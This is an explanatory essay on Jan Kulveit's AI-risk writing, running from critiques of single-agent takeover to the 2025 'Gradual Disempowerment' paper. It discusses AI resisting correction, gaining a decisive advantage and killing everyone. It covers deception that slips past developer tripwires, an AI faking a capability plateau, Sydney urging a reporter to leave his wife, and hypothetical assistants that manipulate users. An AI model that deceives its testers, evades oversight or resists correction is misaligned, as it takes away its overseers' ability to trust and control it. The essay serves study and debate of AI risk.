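# Jan Kulveit on AI risk: from the critique of single-agent takeover to gradual disempowerment

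## The takeover picture of AI risk and Kulveit's early objections

Jan Kulveit is an AI safety researcher who studies systems that contain both people and AI. In 2025 he co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper on how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, without any AI seizing power. Much of the older literature on AI risk focused on the takeover scenario, in which one AI system, or several acting together, takes control from humans fairly suddenly. His writing from 2018 onwards is the evidence for whether he moved from worrying about takeover to worrying about gradual disempowerment, or held something like the later view all along.

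Kulveit trained as a physicist and took a PhD at Charles University in Prague. His forum profile lists phase transitions, network science and complex systems as his subjects in those years. He then became a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and that closed in 2024. There he worked on AI alignment, existential risk and "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for humanity's long-run prospects, according to the profile *Jan Kulveit* at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. During the Covid pandemic he co-founded the Epidemic Forecasting project, and he is the last author of Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*. He later co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, which announced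 itself in June 2022.

### One agent, one utility function

The takeover scenario starts from a model of the AI as a single agent. An agent in this sense has beliefs about what its actions will lead to, and it has a utility function: a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. It picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

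which is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of the probability of each outcome given the action times its utility. The mathematicians and economists who developed this model had human decision makers in mind. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions (someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, for instance) chooses as if maximising such a sum. Writers on AI call this VNM rationality, after the two men's initials.

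Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the model to machines. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes it as an overview of "what everyone was thinking up to that point". In outline, Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a very capable AI need not care about people. Most open-ended goals also give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals of staying in operation, improving its own thinking and gathering resources. An AI with a slightly wrong utility function therefore has reason to resist correction. If it is also good at AI research, it can improve itself, and each improved version is better at the next round of improvement, so its capability may rise sharply before anyone else catches up. It may then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in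 power large enough to overcome all opposition, and could shape the future according to its utility function.

The proposed remedy, like the threat, involves a single AI powerful enough to decide the outcome. If several groups are close to building such a system, it doesn't help much if one group's system is safe, because the next group's may not be. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and others concluded that the first group with a powerful aligned AI should use it for a pivotal act, a single powerful action meant to end the danger from unaligned AI for good, for example by making it impossible for anyone else to build unaligned AI. Kulveit later criticised this idea directly.

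The argument depends heavily on its first step and on the speed it assumes. If there is no single agent, or if many systems improve side by side, the argument gives no reason to expect one of them to gain a decisive lead.

### A dissent inside FHI

Eric Drexler, who worked alongside Bostrom, made this objection at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that researchers had borrowed an idealised model of human decision makers, and that actual AI development looked quite different. Companies build systems that perform tasks such as translation, image recognition and search, which Drexler calls services. On his account, fast progress doesn't require a self-improving agent. Advances in AI allow people to gradually automate human tasks, including those that humans still do in AI research, and this leads to further advances. The feedback runs through a whole industry of tools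 and developers, and the services eventually include developing new services.

Translation is Drexler's example of how far this could go without an agent. A translation system might need superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry to do its job perfectly. Its task would still be to turn one text into another, and training it hard for quality and efficiency would focus all that knowledge on translating. Bostrom's own thesis is that any level of intelligence can serve any goal, and Drexler replies that high intelligence can then serve small, bounded goals that give no reason to seize resources.

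Drexler lists several risks from AI services. Some could empower bad actors, some could be seductive and addictive, and a collection of services could begin to behave like an agent though nobody designed one. He also thinks dangerous agents are possible, but he expects that if they arrive, the world will already have superintelligent services that can contain them. This is probably the most contestable part of the report, since the defensive services would have to exist and work by then. FHI published it as a technical report with a notice that the views were not necessarily its own, so a fellow of the institute in 2018 or 2019 could agree or disagree with Drexler.

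### The mind as a crowd

Kulveit's own objection began with the human side of alignment. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), he wrote that he was annoyed by the assumption that a mind is a unified whole that roughly optimises a utility function over states of the world. He thought this was a poor model of humans and not the best model of AI, but that it was still "the paradigm shaping a lot of thoughts and research".

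The post offers another model, which Kulveit calls his best guess, based on ideas from neuroscience. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. Active inference extends this to action: a person who "predicts" a cup in their hand can remove the error by picking up the cup. Kulveit adds that the brain has limited resources and that evolution has built many small goal-directed programs into it. Each of these programs, which he calls sub-agents, tracks a variable such as hunger or social status and signals an error when that variable is off target. The sub-agents may compete with one another.

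This makes beliefs and wants hard to distinguish. A person who strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about, because doing so makes the prediction come true. An AI that infers goals from behaviour would conclude that the person wanted to fail.

The other consequence, Kulveit argues, is that the whole mind need not have a utility function, though a single sub-agent may well have one. He points to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. In a standard version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players can get stuck at 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Suppose the players are two parts of one mind, and an observer records the outcome of each round as if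 it were that mind's choice: defect–defect, then cooperate–defect, and so on. The observer can't in general infer a stable ranking of outcomes from this list, and some entries, such as defect–defect, are worse for both parts than mutual cooperation.

Kulveit thought people's behaviour can still come close to VNM rationality, at least for a while, when one sub-agent is in charge or the parts manage to bargain. He expected this in narrow domains such as trading stocks for money, but much less where money, free time and friendship compete. There, he expected people to trade the same goods at very different rates in different situations.

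If a person is a crowd, "an AI aligned with this person" has several meanings. The post separates four:

1. The AI goes by what the person ends up approving, without asking. Only the winner of the internal contest gets a voice.
2. The AI also asks questions, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine learns a human's goals by interacting with them. By choosing its questions, it can hand more power to one sub-agent than to another.
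3. The AI learns the whole person, including the process by which the parts reach a decision, perhaps as a large neural network trained on human data. With more computing power some parts of this copy may grow faster than others, and the balance among them may shift.
4. The AI tries to do what the person wants and has to work out for itself what that means. It may settle on agreement with one part of the mind, and there may be more than one such resting point.

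Kulveit notes that the first two meanings tend to merge in practice, because an AI that never asks anything can still act in ways that elicit approval. Methods that build a strong AI from a weak one in many small steps, preserving alignment at each, will pass on to the strong AI whichever meaning they started with, along with its defects.

The post warns that many alignment proposals deal only with the conscious, talking part of the mind, the "rider" on the elephant. If that part is mostly busy tracking social rules and shared ideas, an AI that learns values from it may end up serving those rules and memeplexes (clusters of ideas that spread together) rather than the people who carry them. From the memes' point of view, Kulveit writes, "humans are just a substrate, and not necessarily the best one". The passage is a speculative aside of a few lines, too slight to call a theory of disempowerment.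 But it already contains an idea from his later work, that culture can drift away from human interests without an AI seizing power.

The most probing reply came from a commenter who agreed with the conclusions but rejected the argument for them. The commenter pointed out that some versions of active inference reproduce expected-utility maximisation exactly, so the theory alone can't show that humans lack utility functions. The theory also seems to predict that creatures seek the familiar, but real creatures are curious. And if a mind really is a set of agents, each with its own utility function, the commenter considered that "a win", because one would only need to find a fair way to divide utility among them.

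Kulveit answered by assigning a probability to each part of the model. He gave 0.95 to predictive processing as an account of perception, 0.6 to active inference as a basic design of the mind, and 0.99 to limited computation as a key ingredient. He gave only 0.1 to the view that existing theory fully explains where goals come from, and 0.8 to his own bridge between prediction and competing sub-agents. He also noted that some of the research questions don't depend on active inference. That seems right, and it limits the force of the objection. The commenter had a good case against using the neuroscience as a premise, but the prisoner's dilemma argument requires only that the mind have parts with different goals, which one can believe from ordinary experience. On his current profile, Kulveit lists the post as "old but still mostly holds".

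### Aligned with which part?

Five years later, in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Kulveit and Rose Hadshar gave a fuller answer to the commenter's suggestion of a fair division. Kulveit contributed most of the ideas and Hadshar did most of the writing. They treat alignment as a relation between an AI, A, and a human or group of humans, H, and argue that H is usually not aligned with itself. The parts of a self-unaligned H want different things, so "what H wants" has no single meaning.

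Their toy model drops the neuroscience. H has a set of parts p₁ … pₙ with different wants, one shared model of the world, and an aggregation rule Σ that turns the wants into action. Here is a small example with invented numbers. An office worker has three parts, and each part scores three ways to spend the evening.

| | Ambition | Friendship | Rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work until midnight | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
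| Long dinner with friends | 1 | 10 | 4 | 15 |
| Stop at six, short dinner | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Suppose ambition gets its way at the office. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit calls this kind of rule a dictatorship and says it is typically not great for people. An assistant that follows the worker's actual decisions will clear the diary for a night of work, while one that adds up the scores will send the worker home at six. Both can be said to do what the worker wants. Adding up the scores isn't neutral either, because the result depends on how much each part counts. If ambition's scores are tripled, the totals become 31, 17 and 30, and midnight wins again. Kulveit and Hadshar see this problem in the plan to give every part more computing power and let them bargain, since nobody knows whether the parts would grow in proportion, or whether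 they should.

Their own examples show a failure on each side. In the first, someone asks an assistant for help with being more productive, and the assistant follows the request by making them care less about friends, family and art. In the second, someone asks for a nice holiday destination for two. The assistant looks past the request to the parts, works out that years of reflection would end in a break-up, and books somewhere horrible to bring about the break-up.

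Kulveit and Hadshar review the known proposals and find none sufficient. A theorem by the alignment researcher Andrew Critch implies that an efficient compromise between parties with different beliefs will, over time, favour whichever party predicts the world better. They find this "somewhat cruel", since a part could lose influence for being bad at forecasting. Markets may favour values that take little computation. They think Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which would have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, addresses the right problem but is far from something an engineer could train a system on.

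Kulveit and Hadshar also reinterpret a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, declared its love to a *New York Times* reporter and urged him to leave his wife. They suggest that this could be read as alignment with what others wanted, though most people took it for plain misalignment. The reporter presumably wanted a shocking story, which Sydney gave him, and Microsoft had reportedly asked for an engaging chatbot. Kulveit and Hadshar don't claim that Sydney was smart enough to reason this way, and their reading rests on a guess about the reporter's motives. Still, the example illustrates that without an explicit rule for handling conflicting wants, one can describe almost any behaviour as aligned with somebody.

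This problem affects the pivotal act as well as office assistants. Anyone who plans to start by aligning one powerful system has to specify whom to align it with, and by which rule. Kulveit and Hadshar say the habit of postponing that question comes from Yudkowsky. They call postponing it "not a good plan for this world", because weaker systems already have to deal with divided humans and strong systems will mostly develop from weaker ones.

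### Did Kulveit ever hold the takeover view?

Nothing discussed here from Kulveit's time at FHI endorses the takeover scenario, though he comes close to its assumptions in two places.

Kulveit and Vojtěch Kovařík drew up a "risk map" of possible AI systems to help people locate their disagreements. Similar systems lie close together, and each has a score for immediate harm from 0 (no bad effects) through about 2 (the world as it is) to 10 (a universe optimised for suffering). Research reveals parts of the map. People may disagree, for example, about whether a single development step could raise the score from 2 to 7 without warning or would never shift it by more than 1 or 2. For simplicity, Kovařík and Kulveit assume that only one system matters at any time, though they allow that this "system" may be all the world's AI taken together. They list the assumption among the model's limitations,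 so it isn't evidence that they believed in a single dominant AI.

In late 2018 researchers from FHI, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality held a retreat to debate their differences, with Drexler and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant at the centre. Kulveit's *Box inversion hypothesis* (2020) came out of it. It proposes that many problems in MIRI's theory of single agents have a counterpart in Drexler's world of services. MIRI worries that a search process will produce a misaligned sub-agent *inside* the AI. In the services picture, the corresponding worry is that many separate services drift into acting together as a misaligned super-agent, with humanity inside it. An AI that manipulates its operator corresponds to an addictive service. The mapping is loose, as Kulveit acknowledges, and he published it after trying for two years to make it clearer and failing. But he took it as some assurance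 that "the field as a whole is tracking real problems", and that included the people who worried about single agents.

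## Continuity assumptions, the Prague group and the dispute with Yudkowsky, 2022–2024

After leaving FHI, Kulveit built a research group around the idea of many interacting agents. On 4 June 2022, Kulveit and Gavin Leech published *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, which introduced ACS as an academic group with Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak at its core. They start from the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI, or a company and the state that regulates it.

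Researchers usually pick one interface and set the others aside, which is reasonable if the problems hardly affect one another. People do this when they plan to align the first powerful AI with its creators and expect it to sort out politics afterwards. Kulveit and Leech thought it quite likely that the problems interact strongly. In one of their examples, a narrow AI is very good at modelling and persuading people, and aligning it with its owner would have large effects on politics and geopolitics.

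The group planned to work on self-unaligned humans, on hierarchical agency (the relation between an agent made of other agents, such as a company, and its members), and on AI ecosystems, in which many AI systems of differing power coexist and none can take over the rest. In a footnote, Kulveit and Leech write that "superagents" such as companies and states are often more powerful than individual people. They expect this to continue if AI progress is continuous, even as these bodies gradually come to run on machines instead of humans. The 2025 paper relies on a similar mechanism. In the 2022 footnote, Kulveit and Leech use it only as a reason to study hierarchical agency and don't discuss what people would lose.

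### Yudkowsky's objection and Kulveit's answer

Yudkowsky replied under the announcement with what he called "the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". He argued that the interface between developers and one AI is different in kind from every other interface, and "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal". He granted that there are other problems, such as that someone in a lab could sell the code to China and that governments have no idea what is going on. But he argued that the skills for handling them have nothing in common with the skill of building a very smart machine that doesn't kill everyone, and that nobody has a plan for building such a machine. He suspected the group of drawing a neat graph to make solvable problems look related to the unsolved one.

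This criticism is partly right. Kulveit and Leech suggest a deep connection between the safety of a single AI and the safety of an ecosystem, but they give no example of progress on companies or states making an AI easier to align.

Kulveit tried to identify the intuitions behind the disagreement rather than argue directly against the conclusion. He thought Yudkowsky saw sharp boundaries everywhere, such as between weak systems that can neither kill people nor help with alignment and strong systems that could help but will kill by default. Kulveit thought reality was mostly continuous, so the world would get weird before it got extremely weird, and AGI (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would probably arrive in a political world very different from today's.

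He also attributed to Yudkowsky a plan for the first aligned AGI to carry out a pivotal act, and called it "implausible and dangerous". He expected that if progress is continuous, even the most powerful AI would be much weaker than the rest of the world, which would fight back. People would then need "ecosystem alignment", possibly including coordination within the ecosystem to stop superintelligent, unbounded agents from forming. He hoped mathematics could help with this, as the theory of mutually assured destruction had helped prevent nuclear war.

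Kulveit thought it possible that a model in a data centre would stumble on the core of goal-directed reasoning and that everyone would soon be dead, but he wrote that he would "bet more" on AGI arriving in a changed world. He also said he would be much more pessimistic, including about his own work, if he shared the discrete view.

A commenter complained that Kulveit had combined several claims under "continuity": that models which behave very differently lie far apart in the space of possible models, that takeoff (the rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it) will be slow, and that some models will be safe enough to use and strong enough to help with alignment. One can believe some of these without the others. This seems right, and Kulveit's hope depends mostly on the third claim, which a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee.

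Kulveit probably wrote his answer before *Continuity Assumptions*, which he posted on 13 June 2022 and which repeats some of the answer's sentences almost word for word. In the answer, he cites the attention to Yudkowsky's April 2022 "dying with dignity" essay as "just the latest example" of Yudkowsky's influence. He is unlikely to have written that after 5 June, when Yudkowsky published the widely read *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*.

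### A cliff and a steep slope

Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, begins with two drawings of a cliff. One is a step function, which equals 0 up to some point and 1 from there on. The other looks the same from a distance but is only very steep. The curve

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−100x))

is an example. It rises from 0.01 to 0.99 in less than a tenth of a unit, yet it takes every value in between. The continuity assumption is the expectation that the variables that matter in AI, such as generality and skill at deception, behave like the steep curve.

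Kulveit considers differing assumptions about continuity one of the few main sources of disagreement about AI safety. Someone who expects an abrupt change divides AI systems into those before it and those after it, and expects little of what people learn before the change to hold afterwards. If the change is gradual, there are also systems in between.

| Before the step | On the slope | After the step |
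|---|---|---|
| Can't reason far from its training data | Reasons generally, within tight bounds | Carries its abilities into distant domains |
| Too weak to kill people or to solve alignment | Superhuman in some domain, bad at planning to kill everyone | Could solve alignment, but kills by default if unaligned |
| Perhaps misaligned, but not a competent deceiver | Deceptive, but bad at it | Deceives beyond people's ability to notice |
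| Weak acts | Many forces that steer events | Pivotal acts |

AI systems of intermediate power ease two familiar difficulties in alignment. People probably don't have to succeed on the first try. They may also be able to align an AI about as capable as they are, instead of one far smarter, and then preserve that alignment as they train its successors.

Kulveit's example is a large model that developers constantly test on "tripwires", tasks that measure its ability to deceive. If that ability is continuous, the model can't go from very bad at deception to deadly in one training step. At some point the developers would have an AI that tends to deceive but does it badly. They could try alignment methods on it, show it to sceptics, and slow down or stop if its scores began to climb steeply.

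This works only if the slope isn't too steep for the testers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Continuity Assumptions* brought up Lipschitz continuity, a stricter condition that limits how fast a function can change:

|f(t₂) − f(t₁)| ≤ L · |t₂ − t₁|.

If the ability to deceive grows by at most L per hour and developers test every Δt hours, it can grow by at most L · Δt between tests. Developers are safe if that growth is less than the distance from "noticeably deceptive" to "dangerous". Ordinary continuity sets no limit on L, so the tripwire argument also requires progress to be slow compared with testing. Another commenter there noted that people may recognise a process as continuous only afterwards, when they learn which variable they should have been watching.

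Kulveit knew that language models sometimes gain abilities in jumps during training. He replied that a jump in calendar time may be much smaller when plotted against learning effort, as with DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. This is useful mainly to developers, who control the training and can pause it.

### Three hard cases

In the comments on *Continuity Assumptions*, someone imagined a new learning algorithm that reaches the level of a preschooler in its first 24 hours of training and superintelligence in the next 24. The commenter didn't find this realistic, but said it fit the definition of continuity and seemed to bring none of the benefits. Kulveit disagreed, arguing that developers would still choose whether to train past human level, and that with sensible oversight they should notice and stop. He thought they might have that oversight because a small AI disaster had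 already shown people that the technology was dangerous.

The commenter actually forecast a climb of a year or two, which people would waste because the safety problems have no easy solutions and competition rules out a pause. Kulveit still saw a decent chance of stopping around human level, because AI might frighten people by manipulating them before it became generally intelligent, and profits from narrower AI services might create pressure against a race to AGI. Both are guesses about politics. The objection partly holds, because continuity gives people time to stop but doesn't give them a reason to.

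A different commenter asked how developers would know that an AI was at human level, since a misaligned one might fake a plateau there until it was strongly superhuman. Kulveit did not answer, but his tripwire argument suggests that developers should meet AIs that fake a plateau badly before they meet one that does it well. This would help only if developers tested for this particular deception often enough to catch the bad fakers.

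Smooth progress can also reach its milestones in the wrong order. A commenter read Yudkowsky as claiming that AI will become able to kill everyone, if nobody keeps it under control, before people and their AI become able to carry out a pivotal act. Passing the first milestone also makes a sudden difference without any jump in ability, because the new AI can kill everyone when its predecessor couldn't, and developers can't safely give it that option in a test.

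In reply, Kulveit asked to drop both the pivotal act and Y. He wanted to steer towards a path on which no single AI can ever kill everyone, at least until people understand alignment and intelligence much better. He noted that an economy can grow without anyone owning everything. The commenter replied that people would then have to build defences against nanobots, plagues, attacks on the power grid and tricks that start a nuclear war before an out-of-control AI could use any of them, and that some defences may be harder to build than the attacks. People also work under laws and mistrust that wouldn't restrain a rogue AI, and no military is likely to give an AI full access to its nuclear computers to protect them.

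Kulveit did not answer this objection further, and it is the most damaging one. He had described a good outcome, but continuity doesn't show that anyone can achieve it. The comparison with ownership doesn't help much either, because an AI doesn't need to own everything to destroy it.

### Against pivotal acts

Kulveit also thought that looking for pivotal acts steers people's search for solutions toward single dramatic moves and away from processes, such as one that leads a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously, or many small shifts that together change the equilibrium. In June 2022 he put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at roughly 2–5%.

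A defender of pivotal acts objected that Kulveit had the reasoning backwards, and that the sharp break was a conclusion, not an assumption. The defender argued that AGI is an invention, that inventions go from not working to working, and that general intelligence is very powerful. If so, the danger arrives suddenly and someone has to act fast.

In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit guesses that such intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from facts about the world, and that clever people can reinterpret most evidence to fit them. As a sign of this, he points out that the same people tend to expect jumps in AI designs, jumps in the abilities of single systems, and rescue by a sudden act. But the defender's account explains this pattern equally well, since anyone who expects a sudden danger has reason to want a sudden remedy. Kulveit may be right about where some people's intuitions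 come from, but this can't settle whether there will be a step.

### Aligned machines, powerless people

Kulveit did not think continuity made the world safe. He wrote that discontinuity plays a large part in thirteen of the points on Yudkowsky's list, and that on the continuous view those stories of doom become less likely while "different ones take their place". In one of the two he sketched, AI is aligned with the confused moral values of the early 21st century and fills the reachable universe with things of little worth. In the other, the alignment of individual human-level systems is "almost perfect", yet humans end up "completely powerless and also clueless about what's actually happening with the world".

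In this second story, nobody seizes power and no AI needs to be misaligned in the usual sense. So by June 2022 Kulveit had described the outcome at the centre of the 2025 paper, but he hadn't explained how it would come about. The nearest thing to an explanation in his writing that month is the footnote from nine days earlier about companies and states running on machines.

### Which domain goes first

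In *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) expect many AI transitions instead of one, at different times in different domains. In a domain's human period, people clearly outperform AI. In its cyborg period, teams of humans and AI outperform either alone. In its AI period, AI does about as well as the teams, and the human contribution is negligible or harmful. In February 2023 they placed alignment research in the human period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and chess in the AI period.

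A commenter suggested telling the periods apart by asking how best to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period all of it goes to people, and in the AI period all of it goes to AI. In the cyborg period each gets a share, even if the price of one changes tenfold. Under this test, chess is in the AI period if spending on more computing power improves play more than spending on the human does. This helps with the objection that a human with a chess engine should never be worse than the engine alone, because the human can always play the engine's move.

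The order of these transitions could matter a great deal. Kulveit and Hadshar think that automating human coordination faster than power, or alignment research faster than AI research, would reduce the danger. They also consider a world in which AI research and cultural evolution come first. In that world, governments might nationalise the leading labs, concern about AI sentience might come to drive research, or an ideology might emerge "which promotes ceding power to AIs as virtuous and good". This is one speculation among several, and they stress that successful ideologies are very hard to predict.

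They do give a reason to watch culture, though. In early 2023 AI already influenced which ideas spread but created few of them, much as farmers bred better crops long before anyone could edit genes. If most new ideas come to be created and selected in computers, different ideas will succeed. Kulveit had suggested something similar in a 2018 aside about memes.

Cyborg periods may be short, but *Cyborg Periods* treats them as the time when people have the most influence, because AI makes people more powerful and their contribution still affects the result. Once AI is clearly more powerful than humans, it may be too late to change course. People could thus lose control through a series of ordinary transitions that happen at different times in research, persuasion and government.

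Kulveit returned to two older questions later in 2023. *Box inversion revisited* reintroduced his 2020 hypothesis. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, he argued that people can't draw confident lessons about AI takeoff from how culture transformed human abilities, because they know too little about how that happened.

### The missing vertical theory

The group's most ambitious project was a mathematics of hierarchical agency. *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) explains it through a conversation between Kulveit and Claude, Anthropic's language model. Several earlier attempts at an ordinary introduction had never got past the draft stage.

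Kulveit uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent is anything one can describe briefly and usefully in terms of beliefs and goals. He accepts an example from the conversation in which a corporation usually qualifies but a random crowd usually doesn't. Game theory describes how agents on the same level cooperate, threaten and betray one another, but Kulveit thinks there is no equally good theory of how a composite agent and its parts relate.

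Kulveit wants a theory that uses the same kind of mathematical object on every level, so that a company and its employees are both agents in the full sense. Each level should be able to have its own beliefs, and goals about the other levels, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, describes only upward influence, from individual preferences to a collective decision. Markets and traders influence each other, but he told Filan that buying and selling is too limited a form of interaction.

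Existing theories miss the way cult members seem to lose some of their own agency to the group. Members typically approve of what they are doing and share the cult's goals, so comparing utility functions reveals no conflict. Kulveit would like a theory that can express this loss, and also its opposite, a large agent being "kind" to its parts.

A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* doubted that the hierarchical framing was so important but thought the related question of when a group counts as a single agent was worth answering. In the reviewer's toy model, a choice is intentional if it is the single best option for some beliefs and some utility function. Suppose two players each toss a coin to choose heads or tails. Each player's choice can be intentional, because a player who expects the other to exploit any fixed choice does best by being random. But the pair's joint choice can't be intentional,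 because its expected utility is the average over four outcomes, and at least one of those outcomes must be as good as the average. Two intentional agents therefore don't always form a group that is itself an intentional agent. This is a small result about when a superagent exists, and it doesn't address kindness or exploitation. Kulveit had no finished theory in 2024, and he had called the project "a bit of a moonshot".

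Still, he could describe in words the danger he wanted the theory to address. In the May 2024 interview with Filan, he said he didn't think the world was heading towards a single AI that decides everything. He worried that companies and states would gradually move their thinking from human brains to AI and carry on as agents, while individual people became less powerful. Companies and states now treat people fairly well partly because they need them. He expected people to lose that treatment by default if human brains became less useful.

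His evidence was an analogy with countries rich in oil or diamonds, which can fund themselves without depending much on their citizens. He said such countries tend to be less democratic. Filan brought up Norway and Australia. Kulveit replied that decent institutions typically came first in such cases, and that he was claiming only a correlation. His reply gives today's democracies some hope, since they too would have their institutions in place before the new source of wealth arrives. But AI, unlike oil, may replace the people whose work and votes support those institutions.

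## The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment", January 2025

Eight months after the interview with Filan, Kulveit published a full version of his worry about companies and states that no longer need people. He wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. A note marks Kulveit and Douglas as equal contributors, but there is no further account of who did what, so the thesis should be credited to all six. In February 2025 Kulveit wrote that he had been discussing these risks with people for about a year and a half, or since around mid-2023.

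"Gradual Disempowerment" also cites earlier versions of the idea. Krueger and Andrew Critch argued in 2020 that aligning one AI with one person leaves out the problems that arise among many AIs and many people. In 2023, Critch and Stuart Russell classified AI risks to whole societies, including some for which nobody in particular is responsible. Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasted "decisive" catastrophes with smaller harms that accumulate until society breaks down.

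*Gradual Disempowerment* also cites Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* as a case against sudden disempowerment. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where the paper was announced, pointed out that Christiano's essay includes a sudden loss of control. Christiano mainly doubted that AI would surprise everyone by becoming powerful overnight. AIs that everyone already knows to be powerful could still take over quickly, so gradual progress in AI doesn't guarantee a gradual loss of control.

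### Six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call an economy or a government aligned if it broadly rewards and produces outcomes that people want. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large societal systems respond to human action and are fairly aligned today, though nothing guarantees that they will stay so. This is an empirical claim.
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human action, and the systems' need for human work and thought. This is also empirical, but it concerns causes and is harder to check.
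3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want. This is a prediction.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. The first half is empirical and the second a prediction.
5. The systems depend on one another (empirical), so misalignment in one can make the others worse (partly a prediction).
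6. If they become misaligned together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. This is a prediction, along with the judgment that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

The second claim supports most of the rest. Voting, buying and striking are forms of explicit alignment, because people use them to steer a system on purpose. Implicit alignment needs no such effort, as when a state that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools and hospitals even if nobody demands them. The two overlap, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers.

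Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge how much implicit alignment matters, since no society has ever been without it. They note that governments and economies have at times done appalling things, but still ran on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. One commenter asked why modern economies support so many people who don't work, if usefulness is what protects people. Another answered that workers care about relatives and friends who don't work. That explains the present well enough, but it also means that people who aren't useful rely on people who are, and the third claim is about a world where few people are useful.

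### The economy

In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Companies make things people want largely because people earn and spend most of the money. Earlier machines put people out of work, but those people could move to tasks that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens if AI can do nearly all of those tasks too.

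A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut a company that doesn't. A company whose managers check every choice an AI makes will also be slower than a rival that lets the AI decide, so managers may give up control they would rather keep. It takes about two decades to raise and train a skilled worker, whereas a company can copy a trained AI at once. When students, employers and governments expect AI to do the work, they have less reason to invest in human skills, and people fall further behind.

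In an illustration with invented numbers, an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them as wages. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, while the wage share falls to 6%. Later, AI companies bid up land and energy to three times their old price.

| | Before AI | After growth | After land and energy triple in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wage share | 60% | 6% | 6% |
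| Wages | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Land and energy that all wages could buy, at the old prices | 60 | 60 | 20 |

In the middle column, workers are relatively disempowered. They are no poorer than before, but their share of income is a tenth of what it was, and companies have much less reason to care what they want. In the last column, the same wages buy only a third as much land and energy. If that no longer covers food and heating, the workers are absolutely disempowered, even though the economy is ten times its old size.

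A commenter correctly objected that a falling labour share reduces households' power to consume only if the share shrinks faster than purchasing power grows. If the wage share in the example fell only to 12%, wages would double to 120. But the commenter also noted that the argument only requires a fall in the share of spending that reflects human wishes. In this case, that share would still fall fivefold.

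### Culture and the state

Culture has so far spread through human minds, which limits how harmful it can be, because ideas that ruined everyone who held them would soon have no one left to spread them. AI can write stories, choose what people see, keep them company, and pass ideas to other AI systems. The more AI does this, the less an idea's success depends on whether it is good for people. Kulveit and Hadshar had speculated along these lines in *Cyborg Periods*. One sceptic in the LessWrong thread accepted that AI companions and AI-made media would be better tailored to their users, but didn't see how this would deceive everyone about the world so thoroughly that the other changes could go ahead.

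States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers, police and officials. The paper takes up the comparison with oil-rich countries that Kulveit had made to Filan: a government that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little financial reason to give its citizens a say. Citizens may lose even more influence when the state no longer needs them for security, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd and a clerk can quietly fail to enforce a cruel rule. In the LessWrong thread, one author stressed that bureaucracies can now do only what people can think of and their staff are willing to carry out. A state that ran its police and offices on obedient AI wouldn't have this limit.

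### When one system has to rescue another

In February 2025 Kulveit published a follow-up, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, which he presented as his own view and not his co-authors'. In it he says people often play a shell game when they respond to the economic argument. They say that the state will redistribute income. If someone points out that the state may also need people less, they turn to democratic culture, and if culture looks shaky, to economics or regulation. Kulveit finds each answer reasonable on its own, but argues that all these systems protect people partly because they need them, so the protections may all weaken at once.

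Suppose three safeguards each have a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, but if one common cause brings down all three, it is 20%. Kulveit and colleagues propose a plausible common cause but have not measured how strongly it links the systems.

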